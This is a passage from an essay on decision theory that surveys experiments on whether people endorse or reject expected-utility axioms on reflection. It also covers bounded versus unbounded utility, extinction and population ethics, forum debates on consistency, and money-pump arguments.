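Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They compared how often people changed their choices to fit each axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The difference was clear for only two of the six axioms: transitivity, and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't change which of the first two a person prefers. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes.

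People may leave such conflicts alone because they don't understand them. Independence involves mixing gambles together, and the students were also less likely to fix violations of the other two axioms that involve mixing. They may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, the share of conflicts people left alone rose from 33% the first time they met one for a given axiom to 65% the last time.

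However, online participants who scored higher on a test of careful thinking favored independence less. The test had ten puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up independence in 17%. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often, at 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but we would expect the opposite pattern if careful thinkers settled on independence.

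### When people mean it

Critics suspected that this design made the axioms look too good, because almost any sensible rule is attractive next to its opposite, and pictures of coloured circles give people no reason to reject a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the opposite rules and tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn. They described the gambles so that people could see what each option would pay on the same draw. In the final stage, everyone reviewed all their decisions, including those that hadn't violated any axiom.

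One of the four axioms was branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate. Only 40% of people wanted their choices made according to it, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person kept the choices that violated the axiom and ended up rejecting it, and a mistake if the person corrected the choices and ended up endorsing the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these definitions were intentional.

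The new design may instead bias people toward violating the axioms. The researchers chose gambles in which violating an axiom could spare people regret, and they laid out the payments draw by draw, which makes the possible regrets easy to see. Still, the results show that an axiom supported by a large majority in one experiment can be supported by only a minority in another.

Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball studied larger but hypothetical stakes. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, presenting the same decision in several forms that the axioms treat as equivalent. When a student's answers differed, the researchers pointed this out and let the student reconsider, over more than one round. According to Herweg and colleagues, people on average moved towards what the independence axiom requires. Other experiments in which people repeated or revised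 their choices, with no mention of axioms, have also tended to bring them closer to expected utility.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) found that some people who don't know the odds also make choices that they regard as mistakes after thinking them over.

A ceiling on utility predicts caution about large prizes, so it would help to know whether people become more cautious when they revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's data can't show this, because they picked their gambles to produce as many violations as possible. Even a clear result would reveal little about a ceiling, because their largest prize was $30. These experiments test whether people would settle on any utility function at all. When people see a conflict between their choices and the independence axiom, some adopt the axiom, some reject it, and many do neither.

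### Extinction and population

Reflection might matter more for outcomes so large that people have never thought about them. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted a question of Derek Parfit's and asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and extinction.

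Only about a quarter of people chose the second difference. When the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, the share rose to about 40%. When they stipulated that humanity would have an extremely good future if it survived, the share rose to more than three quarters. The stipulation added a fact about the world, so it could have changed people's answers without changing their values. The reminder added much less information but still changed many people's answers.

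We can restate this question as a choice between a certain loss and a gamble. Suppose differences in how bad the outcomes are match differences in utility. Then someone who thinks the second difference is greater would rather lose 80% of humanity for certain than flip a coin between no catastrophe and extinction. Someone who thinks the first is greater would rather flip the coin. Schubert and colleagues didn't offer people this choice, and people might have found the coin flip harder to accept than the comparison.

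In 2022 Philipp Schoenegger and Ben Grodeck studied population ethics with a method closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They asked people about general principles and concrete cases. When the two conflicted, people tended to keep their judgments about the cases and revise the principles. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's gambling experiment, by contrast, students were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule.

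This difference makes sense. Few people feel strongly about whether they want a 20% chance of $10 or a 40% chance of $6, so they can easily give up that preference to follow a sensible rule. They may be much surer that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. But this means people may reach different conclusions on reflection, depending on where they start. Someone who starts from the principle that every happy life adds the same value could end up with an unbounded utility function, while someone who starts by rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion could end up with a bounded one.

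### Must ideal preferences be consistent?

On LessWrong, Harry Altman argued that real people's preferences have no utility function, but that ideal preferences must have a bounded one. He reasoned that a moral theory, or an account of what someone would ideally want, has to be consistent to be useful. He takes consistency to include all of Savage's axioms, which rule out unbounded utility when they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. On his view, anyone whose moral theory has unbounded utility has misdescribed their own ideals.

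Altman answers the objection that lives keep their value however many there are by arguing that we formed this intuition in ordinary situations and shouldn't trust it in extreme ones. Altman thinks simple coherence conditions are much more likely to hold everywhere. Altman concedes that someone could keep unbounded utility without contradiction by refusing to apply it to infinite gambles, but considers this silly.

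One commenter on the post rejected the demand for consistency. Altman had said that the axioms prevent stupid behaviour, and the commenter asked by what standard it was stupid. The standard can't be the person's own preferences, since those are what is being judged, and it is unclear why the person should accept any other. A consistent theory that leaves out some of what they value isn't obviously better than an inconsistent one that includes all of it.

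The commenter thought transitivity was obviously right but saw good reasons to reject independence, continuity and completeness. The commenter's preferences violated independence and continuity, and years of discussing the subject hadn't changed this.

Another participant replied that people's stated preferences can be inconsistent but their real ones cannot. Someone may say that killing is never acceptable, then make an exception for self-defence when asked, which describes the same values more accurately. The participant thought that enough reflection would always lead to a single consistent set of values. The first commenter asked how anyone could check this. If someone still violates independence after years of reflection, the participant can always say that the person hasn't reflected enough.

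The experiments partly support the first commenter. People tend to correct their violations of transitivity, but many keep their violations of independence after seeing an explanation. This is evidence against the prediction that reflection always makes people consistent, though it doesn't show that they are right to keep the violations.

Replacing inconsistent preferences with similar consistent ones can also override something a person cares about. Someone who chooses A and D may value certainty for its own sake, or dread winning nothing after turning down a sure million. If they switch to A and C, they give up D, which they preferred to C. They could instead count "nothing, after refusing a sure million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing", which makes A and D consistent. But this is open to Meacham and Weisberg's objection to building every quirk into the utilities.

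Someone could accept Altman's demand for consistency but doubt that it extends to infinite gambles. If it doesn't, it doesn't imply that utility is bounded, as the discussion of the St Petersburg game showed.

The commenters discussed what this would mean for specifying an AI's values. One suggested looking for consistent values close to our own, since designers could then prove things about how the AI would behave. The critic of consistency called this dangerous, because designers might judge closeness by what was easy to program, and an AI that pursued the substitute values might move the world further from our real ones. The reply was that consistency hardly restricts which values we can choose, since it requires only a ranking of possible worlds, and we can put any world we like at the top. That is true if the AI can bring about whichever world it chooses. If it can't, it also needs to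 rank gambles between worlds, and people disagree about independence and ceilings in those rankings.

### Repairing conflicts as they arise

Kaj Sotala, who proposed ignoring very small chances, observes that people probably don't have coherent preferences and still seem to do fine. Sotala suggests that they could watch for circular trades and similar traps, and change just enough to escape each one, rather than try to make all their preferences fit together.

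The Allais choices can become a trap of this kind. Suppose someone pays a dollar to have D instead of C, and then learns that their ticket is one of the first 11. D now gives them a 10/11 chance of $5 million, while C gives them $1 million for certain. If they now prefer C, they pay another dollar to swap back. If their ticket is one of the other 89, they win nothing with either option and have wasted the first dollar. In both cases they would have been better off keeping C. They can avoid the loss by not paying the first dollar or by resolving not to swap back, and neither requires a utility function for every outcome.

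This is good advice for traps that people meet repeatedly and can recover from. It is less helpful for a decision about human extinction, which might offer no second chance. It also doesn't settle whether utility has a ceiling. Two people could both avoid circular preferences in the Lifespan Dilemma, one by refusing a trade near the start and the other by accepting that the last gamble is better than the first.

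A post on the Effective Altruism Forum asks whether an incoherent person has any reason to repair their preferences. In the usual argument that they do, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end up with the same pizza and a penny less. Although this looks like a waste to an observer, the person wanted every swap, and the post asks why they should give more weight to the lost penny than to the three improvements.

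The post extends the puzzle with someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would happily pay $2 for an apple and sell it for $1, again and again. Their preferences imply that they don't mind how much money they have. If they also put a dollar value on other things, they should be indifferent about nearly every choice, including whether to become more or less coherent.

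Real people escape this conclusion because they hold some preferences much more firmly than others. Someone who discovered that their views about apples would cost them their savings would change those views. People therefore have a reason of their own to fix conflicts that could make them lose something they clearly care about, but no reason to fix harmless ones unless they also want consistency for its own sake. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students seemed to want that when they asked for their choices to be made according to the axioms, but many then left the conflicts unresolved.

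### Imagining a perfect world

People can also look for a ceiling directly, by imagining better and better worlds. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that each improvement seems to add less, both when adding happy people and when making one person extremely happy. A commenter found this more persuasive than the mathematical arguments for a ceiling, but wondered whether the feeling comes only from the way people get used to good things, and whether it would apply to suffering too.

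We would expect people to feel that improvements add less and less if their utility had a ceiling, but also if it were logarithmic, which has no ceiling. The feeling may also reflect the limits of imagination. Most people probably picture a trillion happy lives the same way they picture a quadrillion, as with the birds in the oil ponds.

Another commenter objected that a person who neared the upper bound of their utility would care less and less about each new thing, until they were too jaded to care about anything. The commenter called this "utility death" and expected that people who could cure ordinary death could cure this too.

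The objection rests on a confusion between utility and enthusiasm. Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, small gains near the ceiling can still matter to a person as much as anything else they could gain. But the ceiling affects how they compare those gains with what they already have. Suppose losing everything has utility 0, the ceiling is 1, and the person's life is at 0.999. They would refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1% chance of losing everything, however good the prize. They might still be eager to learn new things while being very careful about everyday risks such as crossing the road.
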